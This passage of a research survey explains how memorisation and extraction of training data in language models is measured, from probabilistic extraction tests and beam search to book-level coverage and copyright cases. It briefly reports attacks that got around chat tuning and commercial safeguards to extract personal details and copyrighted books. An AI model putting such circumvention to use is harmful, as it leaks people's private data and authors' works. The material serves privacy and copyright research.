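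- memorised passage: 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405
- best alternative: 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165

Greedy decoding takes the 0.55 token and cannot go back, so it never produces a passage that random sampling would produce in about two attempts out of five. Beam search would find the passage with only two beams. The passage's running probability never falls below 0.405, which leaves at most 0.595 for all its rivals together, so no more than one rival can have a higher probability.

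Hayes and colleagues found a real case of this in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. From a 50-token prefix, greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and its output diverged from the suffix. When the correct token was supplied, the remaining 13 all ranked first. Random sampling produced the whole suffix with probability 16.2%. A 50-token suffix would have about this probability if the model gave 49 of the tokens a probability of 0.99 each and the remaining token 0.265.

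The researchers' other examples come from Wikipedia. In an entry on a Japanese handball player, greedy decoding gave the year of his Olympic Games as 1984 instead of 1988, while sampling produced the correct suffix 9.09% of the time. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because the prefix gives the player's year of birth, which leaves only a few plausible Games. A model that had learned the standard layout of such entries could produce the right one by chance.

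### Counting attempts

Hayes and colleagues proposed a measure that allows for repeated attempts. They split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, and call the passage **(n, p)-discoverably extractable** if *n* samples from the model, each prompted with the prefix, have a probability of at least *p* of producing the exact suffix at least once. The measure depends on the sampling rule as well as the model. With greedy decoding and *n* = *p* = 1, it reduces to the standard test.

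The two numbers are linked through the extraction probability, *p_z*, which is the chance of producing the suffix in a single attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p_z*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p_z*)^*n*. The passage therefore qualifies if

1 − (1 − *p_z*)^*n* ≥ *p*.

Rearranging gives (1 − *p_z*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *p*. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − *p_z*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

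*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *p_z*).

For the Pythia passage, *p_z* is 0.162. A 95% chance of at least one success requires log(0.05) / log(0.838) = 16.95 attempts, which rounds up to 17. The table gives the number of attempts for other values.

| Extraction probability | Attempts for a 50% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.162 | 4 | 17 | 40 |
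| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 6,905 |

Hayes and colleagues don't recommend specific values of *n* and *p*, because the acceptable risk depends on the text. A developer might tolerate a model that often reproduces stock phrases but not one that outputs a phone number once in a thousand attempts. Someone trying to extract a phone or card number can often check each guess elsewhere, so one success among many failures may do harm. A developer who limits how many queries each user can make could use that limit as *n*.

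### One pass through the model

Estimating *p_z* by sampling would take thousands of attempts for many passages. Fortunately, anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate it directly:

1. Give the model the whole passage, including the suffix.
2. At each position, take the model's probabilities for the next token, given the true text up to that point.
3. Adjust them to the sampling rule. Hayes and colleagues mainly used top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40, which sets every probability outside the 40 highest to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
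4. Read off the probability of the token that actually comes next.
5. Multiply the 50 probabilities for the suffix.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) point out in *How much more extraction risk do we find* that this is faster than greedy decoding, because the model can process all 100 tokens of a known passage at once but has to generate new text one token at a time. The same pass also gives the result of the greedy test, since greedy decoding succeeds exactly when every suffix token ranks first. Testers can reuse the stored probabilities for other sampling rules or for a different split between prefix and suffix.

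Hayes and colleagues checked the method by having the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The observed frequencies matched the calculated ones.

### Results on the Enron emails

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile, and split each passage into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The last column of the table is the ratio of the two rates.

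| Model | Greedy rate | Maximum rate with top-40 sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% | 7.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% | 5.2 |

The gap between the two rates grows from 7.7 percentage points for the smaller model to 13 for the larger. Hayes and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding underestimates extraction more for larger models. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates falls.

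The maximum rate is the share of emails that the model would eventually reproduce given unlimited attempts. It has a ceiling only because of the sampling rule. If any token of a suffix falls outside the 40 most probable, the suffix has a probability of zero, and for Pythia 2.8B this was true of about 9,000 of the 10,000 emails. Plain sampling gives every token some chance, so with unlimited attempts its maximum would be 100%. The 9.04% is therefore an upper limit on what one sampling rule can produce, and some of those emails would take an impractical number of attempts. A more useful figure comes from plain sampling with 100 attempts per email, which would almost certainly produce about 250 of the suffixes, or 2.5%. That is still nearly twice the greedy rate. (Few of these successes are likely to be lucky guesses, since the model very rarely reproduced emails from a collection it had not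 seen.)

Cooper and colleagues have since proposed counting attempts as part of the definition of extraction. By their calculation, a model would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing a suffix with a probability of 10^−21. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Such a suffix may still be memorised if comparable text that the model never saw is even less probable. But Cooper and colleagues would call it extractable only if the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. By these standards, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

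### When greedy decoding overstates the risk

Greedy decoding can also extract passages that users would seldom see, because each token of a suffix can be the most likely next token even when the suffix as a whole is unlikely.

For Pythia 2.8B, Hayes and colleagues found that the rate under sampling reached the greedy rate of roughly 1.3% only after about 17 attempts per email when they required a 50% chance of success, and about 169 when they required 99.9%. Both figures imply that roughly 1.3% of the emails had at least about a 4% chance of being extracted on each attempt. With fewer than 10 attempts and a high required chance of success, the rate was close to zero. A developer who publishes only a greedy rate may therefore overstate what a casual user would encounter and understate what a persistent one could extract.

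Sampling from more tokens similarly makes some suffixes possible to generate but lowers the probability of others. When Hayes and colleagues required only a 10% chance of success, a single attempt sampling from the two most probable tokens gave an extraction rate of about 1.5%, higher than sampling from the top 40. With enough attempts, sampling from 40 tokens extracted more.

Greedy and probabilistic tests can rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate on the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but under sampling GPT-Neo had the higher rate for every number of attempts. Hayes and colleagues say someone relying on greedy decoding would wrongly conclude Pythia was the riskier model. The greedy comparison is also less precise. Pythia's rate of 0.76% comes from only 76 emails, so chance could account for a small difference. Sampling probabilities use information from many more of the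 passages.

### Why exact copies are not enough

The probability of reproducing the exact suffix still excludes outputs that differ from it by a single comma. Such near-copies also matter for safeguards, because some products try to prevent copying by blocking exact matches. GitHub Copilot, for example, has an option to block suggestions that match public code.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter to see what would get past it. Whenever the next token would complete a 10-token sequence that occurred at least 10 times in the Pile, the filter made the model choose another token. GPT-Neo's outputs became less similar to the training text on average, but some were still recognisable copies. The model could make an occasional small change, such as misspelling a word, changing the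 spacing or replacing "and" with "&", then go back to the memorised text.

Ippolito and colleagues also repeated the prefix test with a looser rule. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many short runs of words or tokens two texts share, and counted an output as memorised if it scored above 0.75. In the most extreme case, this doubled the amount of memorisation found. They chose the threshold by looking at examples and warn that it could overcount or undercount memorisation. Some outputs above 0.75 might not seem like copies to a person, and a close paraphrase could score well below it.

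A rule based on counting edits is easier to interpret. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Unlike the memorisation score of Biderman and colleagues, it counts one extra token near the start as a single edit.

Cooper and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. They prompted the 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's first Llama family with the sentence about Tom and Daisy being "careless people". Three of its possible continuations were:

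| Continuation | Edits from the original | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output, with an ellipsis in place of the final full stop | 1 | 0.1477 |
| Exact text | 0 | 0.1431 |
| Another variant | 2 | 0.0671 |

The standard test records a failure here because of one punctuation mark. Beam search that returned only the most probable continuation would also have failed, since the greedy output is slightly more probable than the exact text. The three continuations together have a probability of 0.358, two and a half times that of the exact text alone.

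### Finding near-copies with beam search

The full probability of a near-copy is the sum of the probabilities of every string within the permitted number of edits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than 10^12 variants that differ from it by at most two substitutions, which is too many to calculate each one's probability separately.

Sampling avoids having to list the near-copies but needs many attempts. If near-copies have a combined probability of 0.001, then 100,000 samples would contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate the probability to within about 10%. Generating 100,000 continuations for every passage in a test would be far too slow.

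*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, the paper that Cooper and colleagues' example accompanies, describes a much cheaper method. It adapts beam search to follow the same sampling rule as the model. With 20 beams and top-40 sampling, it works as follows:

1. Start from the prefix and calculate the probabilities of the next token.
2. Keep the 40 most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
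3. Extend every continuation in the beam by each of its 40 tokens, giving up to 800 candidates. Multiply each candidate's probability so far by that of the new token.
4. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the candidates are 50 tokens long, but skip the discarding at the last step, so that up to 800 remain.
6. Select the candidates within five edits of the true suffix and add up their probabilities.

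The total is a lower bound on the probability of producing a near-copy, because it adds up the exact probabilities of the near-copies the search found and leaves out any it missed. For the *Gatsby* passage, the total was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text. The method involves no random draws, so repeating it should give the same answer. It takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

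A search this narrow works because memorised text stays close to the model's top-ranked tokens. Any token that does not rank first has a probability of at most 0.5, so a continuation with ten such tokens has a probability of at most 0.5^10, just under 0.001. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 must therefore use the top-ranked token in at least 41 positions. Beam search concentrates on such continuations, although it can still discard one whose early tokens have low probabilities.

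In another version, the program also removes candidates that can no longer finish within five edits. This leaves more room for promising ones and lets the search stop early when no candidates remain. The program removes a candidate only when no possible ending could keep it within five edits, because a later insertion or deletion can realign a misaligned text.

### How much more the search finds

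The researchers applied four versions of the test to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. For the probabilistic versions, they counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001.

| | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing five edits raised the greedy rate by more than calculating probabilities did, and it requires no extra model computation. Using both raised the rate about fourfold. Part of the increase from calculating probabilities comes from the threshold, because a passage that the model would produce once in a thousand attempts now counts. The rates for unseen Wikipedia text stayed close to zero in all four versions.

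The results were more striking for *The Great Gatsby*. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages had a probability below 0.001 for the exact text but above 0.001 once near-copies were included. For 1,289 of these, the model could never produce the exact text under top-40 sampling. Many were well above the threshold once near-copies were included, with an average near-copy probability of 0.086. One near-copy differed from the original only in a space after a dash, and that version alone had a probability of 0.777.

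These differences may arise because the model was trained on several editions of the book. If so, an exact-match test partly measures whether the tester happened to pick the edition the model memorised best. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had only 76 passages that qualified through near-copies alone, while the 70-billion-parameter version had 21 times as many. Exact matching would therefore have understated how much more of the novel the larger model could reproduce. This may not hold for all text. When the researchers tested Pythia on the Enron emails, the exact version accounted for a larger share of the probability in larger models.

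### Diffusion language models

The prefix test suits models that generate text from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start with a text in which some or all tokens are hidden and fill in the gaps over multiple steps, often several tokens at a time and in no fixed order.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended (n, p)-discoverable extraction to these models. The tester hides any chosen set of tokens in a passage, and the passage is extractable if the model has a probability of at least *p* of restoring all of them exactly at least once in *n* attempts. Hiding only the last 50 tokens gives the familiar prefix test. One pass is no longer enough to calculate *p_z*, which depends on the order in which the model fills the gaps, so the researchers average it over many random trials.

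Luo and colleagues also found that using more steps makes exact recovery more likely. Suppose two hidden tokens could be "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles", each with probability 0.5. A model that fills both gaps at once chooses each token independently, so it gets the right city only a quarter of the time and sometimes writes "San Angeles". If it fills one gap first and uses that token to choose the other, it is right half the time. They prove that dividing the same filling order into finer steps never reduces the probability of exact recovery, provided that seeing more of the correct text never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover. Their experiments, which ranged from a single step to one step per token, agreed with this.

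To compare the two kinds of model, they trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data, then trained both for one pass through the Enron emails. They also gave LLaDA, an existing diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, the same Enron training. Each prompt was the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number. The table shows how many of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers each model had at least a 50% chance of producing within 10,000 attempts.

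| Model | Steps | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 1.1B | One | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B | One per token | 16 | 0 |
| Left-to-right, 1.1B | – | 213 | 5 |
| LLaDA, 8B | One | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA, 8B | One per token | 179 | 23 |

The 1.1-billion-parameter diffusion model leaked far fewer addresses than its left-to-right counterpart, even when it filled in one token at a time, so the number of steps cannot explain the whole difference. The training method probably accounts for much of it. A model trained to fill random gaps is trained less on continuing long unbroken passages, which is what this test requires. Testing with tokens hidden throughout the text might reveal memorisation that prompting with a prefix does not.

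The absolute numbers warrant some caution. A 50% chance of extraction in 10,000 attempts corresponds to a probability of only about 1 in 14,000 per attempt. Luo and colleagues removed prompts that contained other email addresses, but a person's name in the prompt could still help a model guess an address. Both problems affect all the models, so they matter less for comparing models than for the counts.

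### Code that does the same thing

Two programs can have almost no text in common and still do the same job, so a model could reproduce the logic of a program without coming within a few edits of it. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, call this functional memorisation. They count a function (a self-contained piece of a program) as memorised in this way if it meets three conditions:

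- the model's version behaves like the original;
- its text is not a near-copy, with a BLEU score below 0.75;
- a similar model that has not trained on the data in question fails to produce a version with the same behaviour.

The last condition is meant to exclude functions that any competent model could write from the prompt.

The researchers gave each model the first line of a function, which states its name and inputs, along with up to 250 tokens of the preceding code. An AI coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about 10 inputs. The two counted as equivalent if they gave the same results on at least 80% of the inputs. Results included returned values, errors, printed text and changes to files. The inputs had to exercise at least 80% of the lines in the original and produce at least two different results.

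In one example, a function in the training data contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a function with the same values but a different structure. It gave the same results as the original on 80% of the inputs, although its BLEU score was only 0.26. A version of the model saved before it trained on that data matched the original on none of the inputs.

Across four models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. The rates were between 1.0% and 3.4% for OLMo 3 32B and generally lower for the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers used another language model to select functions with logic that an owner might want to protect, so these rates are not estimates for code in general.

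Comparing text and running the code identified largely different sets of functions. In the OLMo 3 32B tests, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that behaved like the original. Of the functions with similar text, 66.9% behaved differently from the original. Many of these shared standard code or comments with it but differed in the code that determined their behaviour.

Generalisation is harder to rule out here than with exact copies. The comparison models had missed other training data besides the functions under test, so the later models may simply have become better programmers. Python functions that OLMo 3 32B reproduced in behaviour but not in text had on average 83 counterparts in the training data with similar meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Meeus and colleagues suggest removing such counterparts before training to reduce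 leakage, but a model trained on 83 versions may also have learned a common technique rather than any one author's code. The city example is more convincing because nobody could work out its arbitrary values from the function's name.

Running the code takes between two and five minutes per function, depending on the language, so Meeus and colleagues looked for a faster test. The best option was to prompt a language model to classify pairs of functions as equivalent or not. It found 68% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Only about 2% of the pairs in that experiment were equivalent, so roughly four in ten of the flagged pairs would be false alarms. A language model could narrow down the candidates, but someone would still have to run the code to confirm them.

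## Measurements of released models and of whole books

Many developers now run the prefix test on their own models and publish the result in the model's technical report. Hayes and colleagues describe this as routine and cite seven examples, from Google, Meta and EleutherAI. Developers have the training data needed for the test, but most keep it secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

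### Extraction rates in release reports

The earliest of these reports are Google's on PaLM (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023). The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a memorisation rate of about 1% for PaLM with prompts of about 50 tokens, and Nasr and colleagues give roughly 1% for a group of models that includes PaLM 2.

*Gemma* (2024), the report on Google's first family of small models with downloadable weights, reuses the PaLM 2 method. The developers took 10,000 documents from each collection in the training data and used the first 50 tokens of each document as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix. Besides exact matches, they counted approximate matches with an edit distance of up to 10%, or five edits in a 50-token suffix.

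Memorisation rates in Google's models have fallen since then. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports rates below 0.1%, and even its approximate rate is lower than the first Gemma's exact rate. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) shows a further fall, though only as bars on a logarithmic chart, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same trend among Google's large models. Data filtering may be one reason. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists it as a way to reduce recitation (the repetition of training text).

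Meta's method, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is closer to the duplication-normalised sample. Meta indexed every run of *n* tokens in the training data, drew passages with different numbers of copies, and weighted the results by how common each kind of passage was. An output counted as a success if it contained the exact true continuation.

| Model | Sample | Prefix and suffix (tokens) | Match | Result |
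|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | Training passages | About 50, then 50 | Exact | About 1% |
| PaLM 2 (2023) | 10,000 documents per corpus | 50 + 50 | Exact | Roughly 1% |
| Gemma (2024) | 10,000 documents per corpus | 50 + 50 | Exact, and within 10% | Similar to PaLM; approximate about 1.5 times exact |
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | Training passages | 50 + 50 | Exact, and within 10% | Approximate about 14 times exact |
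| Gemma 2 (2024) | Spread across corpora | 50 + 50 | Exact, and within 10% | Below 0.1% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Weighted by frequency | "50-gram" | Output includes exact text | 8B: 0.24%; 70B: 0.55%; 405B: 1.03% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Weighted by frequency | "1000-gram" | Output includes exact text | 8B: 1.11%; 70B: 3.56%; 405B: 3.91% |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Spread across corpora | 50 + 50 | Exact, and within 10% | Below all earlier Google models; approximate about 24 times exact |
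| VaultGemma (2025) | About 1 million passages | 50 + 50 | Exact and approximate | None detected |
| Apertus (2025) | Inserted book passages | Up to 5,000 in the prefix | ROUGE-L | 0.18, as for unseen text |

The Llama 3 results show the same size effect in much larger models. In the 50-token test, each tenfold increase in size multiplied the rate by about 2.3 or 2.4. In the 1,000-token test, the rate tripled between 8 and 70 billion parameters but rose by only a tenth between 70 and 405 billion. Meta does not explain how it divided the 1,000 tokens between prompt and continuation. The higher rates in this test suggest that most of the extra length went into the prompt, since a longer continuation would be harder to reproduce.

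Google also checked the memorised outputs for personal information and found some possible cases in the first Gemma, but none in Gemma 3 or Gemini 2.5. This is only mildly reassuring, because the newer models produced few memorised outputs to check.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Each developer tests its models on different text. Google tested PaLM and PaLM 2 on text that both models had trained on. The first Gemma shared much less training data with them, and on the shared text it seemed to memorise far less than PaLM. But when Google estimated memorisation across Gemma's whole training set, the rate was about the same as PaLM's.

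The average also depends on how the sources are weighted. Suppose web pages make up 95% of a training set and code makes up 5%, and a model can reproduce 0.1% of the web passages and 2% of the code. A sample with equal numbers of passages from each source gives a rate of 1.05%, while weighting by size gives about 0.2%. Meta weighted its averages. The Gemma 3 developers spread their sample "uniformly across different corpora", which could mean taking equal numbers from each corpus or sampling in proportion to size.

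Exact rates probably exaggerate the improvement in Google's models, because the ratio of approximate to exact matches has grown from 1.5 to 24. For example, if an older model had an exact rate of 0.5% and a newer one had 0.005%, the newer model would look 100 times better. With those two ratios, however, their approximate rates would be 0.75% and 0.12%, a difference of only about six times. One possible cause is deduplication, which removes exact copies more reliably than altered ones and may leave the model with several competing versions of a text.

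The amount of text in 50 tokens depends on the model's vocabulary. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, eight times as large as that of the first Llama models. Larger vocabularies usually divide the same text into fewer tokens, so a 50-token suffix contains more words and is harder to reproduce.

Developers also differ in how they treat predictable text. The *Apertus* developers excluded suffixes with little variety in their wording, and Carlini and colleagues excluded passages that GPT-2 could complete. Meta and Google describe no such correction for Llama 3 or Gemma 3, although Cooper and colleagues point out that the standard test sometimes succeeds on text a model never saw.

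The same percentage can represent very different amounts of text. One per cent of the Pile is about 3 billion tokens, but one per cent of a 15-trillion-token training set is 150 billion.

Researchers can remove some of these differences by testing several models in the same way. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gives results for models with public training data, using about 1,000 passages per dataset and ten attempts at each. For every model, the suffix was 50 tokens long as counted by the Llama 2 tokeniser. OLMo 3 reproduced the suffix in 1.28% of attempts (95% range 0.67% to 1.98%), and Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, in 2.15% (1.35% to 3.01%). The ranges overlap, so the test does not clearly show a difference between the two models.

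The ranges are wide because the results depend heavily on a few repeated passages. Only 26 of Comma's 1,000 passages occurred ten or more times in its training data, but the model reproduced them in 48.5% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for passages that occurred once. Those 26 passages account for nearly 60% of its successes. A sample with ten more such passages would have given a noticeably higher rate.

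### What outsiders can extract

These tests use prompts from the training data, which outsiders usually do not have. Nasr and colleagues therefore distinguish **discoverable memorisation**, which a tester can find by prompting with the true prefix, from **extractable memorisation**, which someone can find without access to the training data.

The prefix test had given a figure of about 1% and the attack on GPT-2 a figure of 0.00001%, which suggested a 100,000-fold gap. To measure the gap properly, Nasr and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 attack on models with public training data. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and used a suffix array to find every run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. These runs made up between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output. GPT-Neo 6B produced 591,475 different memorised 50-token strings.

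They then generated several hundred billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B and checked which passages from the 2022 study appeared:

| | Found with the true prefix | Not found with the true prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared in the attack's output | 1,799 | 618 |
| Did not appear | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The prefix test found 5,010 memorised passages, and the attack recovered about 36% of them. The true gap for this model was therefore roughly a factor of three, not 100,000. The attack also recovered 618 passages that the prefix test had missed, a quarter of the attack's total. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the test missed them because it used greedy decoding.

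The amount of memorised text an outsider can extract also depends on how much output they generate. At first, Pythia 1.4B produced more distinct memorised strings than GPT-Neo 6B, but it began to repeat itself sooner, and the larger model eventually overtook it. A test that generated too little output would have wrongly ranked Pythia 1.4B above GPT-Neo 6B.

Nasr and colleagues tried to estimate the total amount of memorised text from a limited sample. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking *N* fish, later catching *K* more, and counting the number *L* that already have marks. The estimate is *NK*/*L*. For memorised text, this estimate is too low because a model is far more likely to produce some strings than others, so the second sample contains too many repeats. A method based on how often each string has appeared so far worked better, but still underestimated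 the total for GPT-Neo 6B.

The same team also tested the chat-tuned model GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of ChatGPT. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output consisted of long copied passages, compared with 0.85% for a related model that OpenAI had not tuned for chat. The researchers then found a way around the chat tuning that raised the rate about 150-fold. For $200, they obtained more than 10,000 distinct passages, some containing personal details. The longest was over 4,000 characters. Chat tuning had made the model less likely to output memorised text but had not removed the text from its weights.

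That attack was specific to one model, and Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. The result still matters for interpreting release reports, because Google and Meta ran their prefix tests on the pre-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 3, before chat tuning. The published rates therefore give a better idea of what the weights contain than of what chat users will see.

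### How an average can hide a whole book

Copyright disputes concern particular works, and an average over a training set reveals little about any one of them. For example, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training.

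If all the books were the same length, a model could produce this average by memorising 0.6% of every book, or by memorising 1,200 books completely and nothing from the others. Llama 3.1 70B is between these extremes, having memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984* but little or nothing of most of the books tested.

To measure memorisation of individual books, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues moved a window through the text:

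1. Take 100 tokens from the start of the book and split them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
2. Calculate the suffix's extraction probability.
3. Move forward 10 characters and repeat to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, gives about 27,000 windows.
4. Mark every character that lies in at least one suffix whose probability is above a chosen threshold.
5. Divide the number of marked characters by the length of the book.

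The result is the book's **extraction coverage**. The main threshold was 0.1%, as for *Beloved*. A suffix reaches this threshold if the model gives each correct token a probability of about 87%.

The windows overlap because outsiders do not know how the developers divided books into training sequences, and a different starting point can change the result. The overlap also makes coverage a generous measure. A 50-token suffix is about 200 characters long, so most characters lie in about 20 suffixes, and a character counts as covered if just one of those windows is above the threshold. A book with 50% coverage may therefore have far fewer than half its windows above the threshold.

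### Results for 200 books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied this method to 14 models and 200 books from Books3. They chose 100 books at random and picked the other 100 themselves, including popular books, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta. The experiments took 394 GPU-days.

Most models had memorised little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised more than any other model tested, coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books. But coverage of some books was far higher. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Each column uses a stricter threshold than the one before.

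| Book | Model | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| *Harry Potter* | Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 1 65B | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Pythia 12B | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

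All three models had trained on Books3. At the main threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* was about 96%. The models reproduced almost nothing from David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* or Graham Greene's *The Third Man* except the copyright notices.

Popularity probably explains much of the difference between books, because popular books have more copies and quotations online. For example, the seven largest models had all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain widely copied quotations. A model can therefore memorise parts of a book without having trained on the book itself.

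Models of similar size can memorise very different amounts of the same book, which the book's popularity cannot explain. Llama 3.1 70B had 49.1% coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether they used Books3 to train these models, so the gap may reflect the training data, the training method or both. Among Meta's models, newer ones usually memorised more than older ones of similar size, the opposite of the trend in Google's reports.

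Larger models usually memorise more, but a smaller model can have higher coverage of a particular book. At the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B had higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, though both models' coverage was so low that a few lines of standard text could account for the difference.

*Memorization* (2025) describes another test of whole books, in which models continued the text from their own output. Llama 3 70B stayed closer to the originals than Llama 3.1 70B did, whereas Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found very similar window results for the two models. This test is harder because one early mistake can disrupt everything after it, so small differences in memorisation may have large effects.

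The similarity scores in that test do not measure memorisation alone. For two books that Project Gutenberg added after the training cutoff, the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 scored higher than the other two models. It may have been better at imitating the style. But the models could also have seen these texts elsewhere, because Project Gutenberg mostly publishes old books.

### Extraction from production models

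A book with high coverage can still be hard to extract. The window test supplies half of every 100-token passage, and a suffix at the 0.1% threshold would take about 1,000 random attempts on average to generate. *Harry Potter* was an exception. Given a six-token prompt, Llama 3.1 70B produced a copy of the book that scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Commercial chat products have safeguards that downloadable models lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these products in August and September 2025. They measured how much of a book appeared in the output in long, nearly exact passages. The best results for *Harry Potter* were:

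| Model | Share of the book extracted | Safeguards circumvented? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

*Harry Potter* was again unusual. Most experiments on eleven in-copyright books extracted 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two of them. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against using the results to rank the models. The results are also lower bounds, since the researchers did not try to extract as much as possible. All four companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

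### Whether a model contains a copy

Researchers agree that these models can output memorised text, but lawyers disagree about whether that makes the weights a copy of it. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that it does. They reason that a model that can generate a long passage must have it encoded in its weights, because the passage could not come from anywhere else, and they think this meets the definition of a copy in US copyright law. The US Copyright Office has taken a similar position. Lemley and Cooper agree that the text is encoded but predict that courts will ask how easily someone can extract it. On their reading of current law, a model contains a copy of a work only if extraction is straightforward, which they consider unsatisfactory as policy. (Cooper is an author of both papers, and Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits.) Google's developers reject the description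 in a footnote to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, where they write that a model memorises "attributes" of its training data and that they do not mean it contains a copy.

If a model's downloadable weights legally count as a copy of a text, every download makes another copy, even if nobody ever prompts the model for the text. Developers could still argue fair use, a US defence that allows some copying without permission. In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, and an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its training images. The Munich ruling is under appeal. US courts have not yet decided the question. Under Lemley and Cooper's practical test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor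 fit for such claims, because one author's result is weak evidence about another's.

### Why the parties in court cite different rates

In September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations asked a US judge to decide their copyright dispute without a trial. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, a rate of 0.00012%. The expert for the *New York Times* found a rate of 0.00011%. The publishers' experts also sent more than 250 million prompts to various models, including some not available to the public, to see what they could extract. They obtained parts of up to 2.6% of the works in the case, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each.

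The second rate is about 20,000 times the first, but the two do not conflict, because OpenAI's figure is a share of conversations and the publishers' figure is a share of works after a determined attempt to extract them. Hardly anyone uses ChatGPT to recite a particular news article. OpenAI's figure is more useful for estimating how often readers get articles from ChatGPT. At that rate, a billion similar conversations would contain about 1,200 copies. The publishers' figure is more relevant to what the weights contain, but it is only a lower bound, because different prompts might have extracted more.

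## Separating memorised text from predictable text
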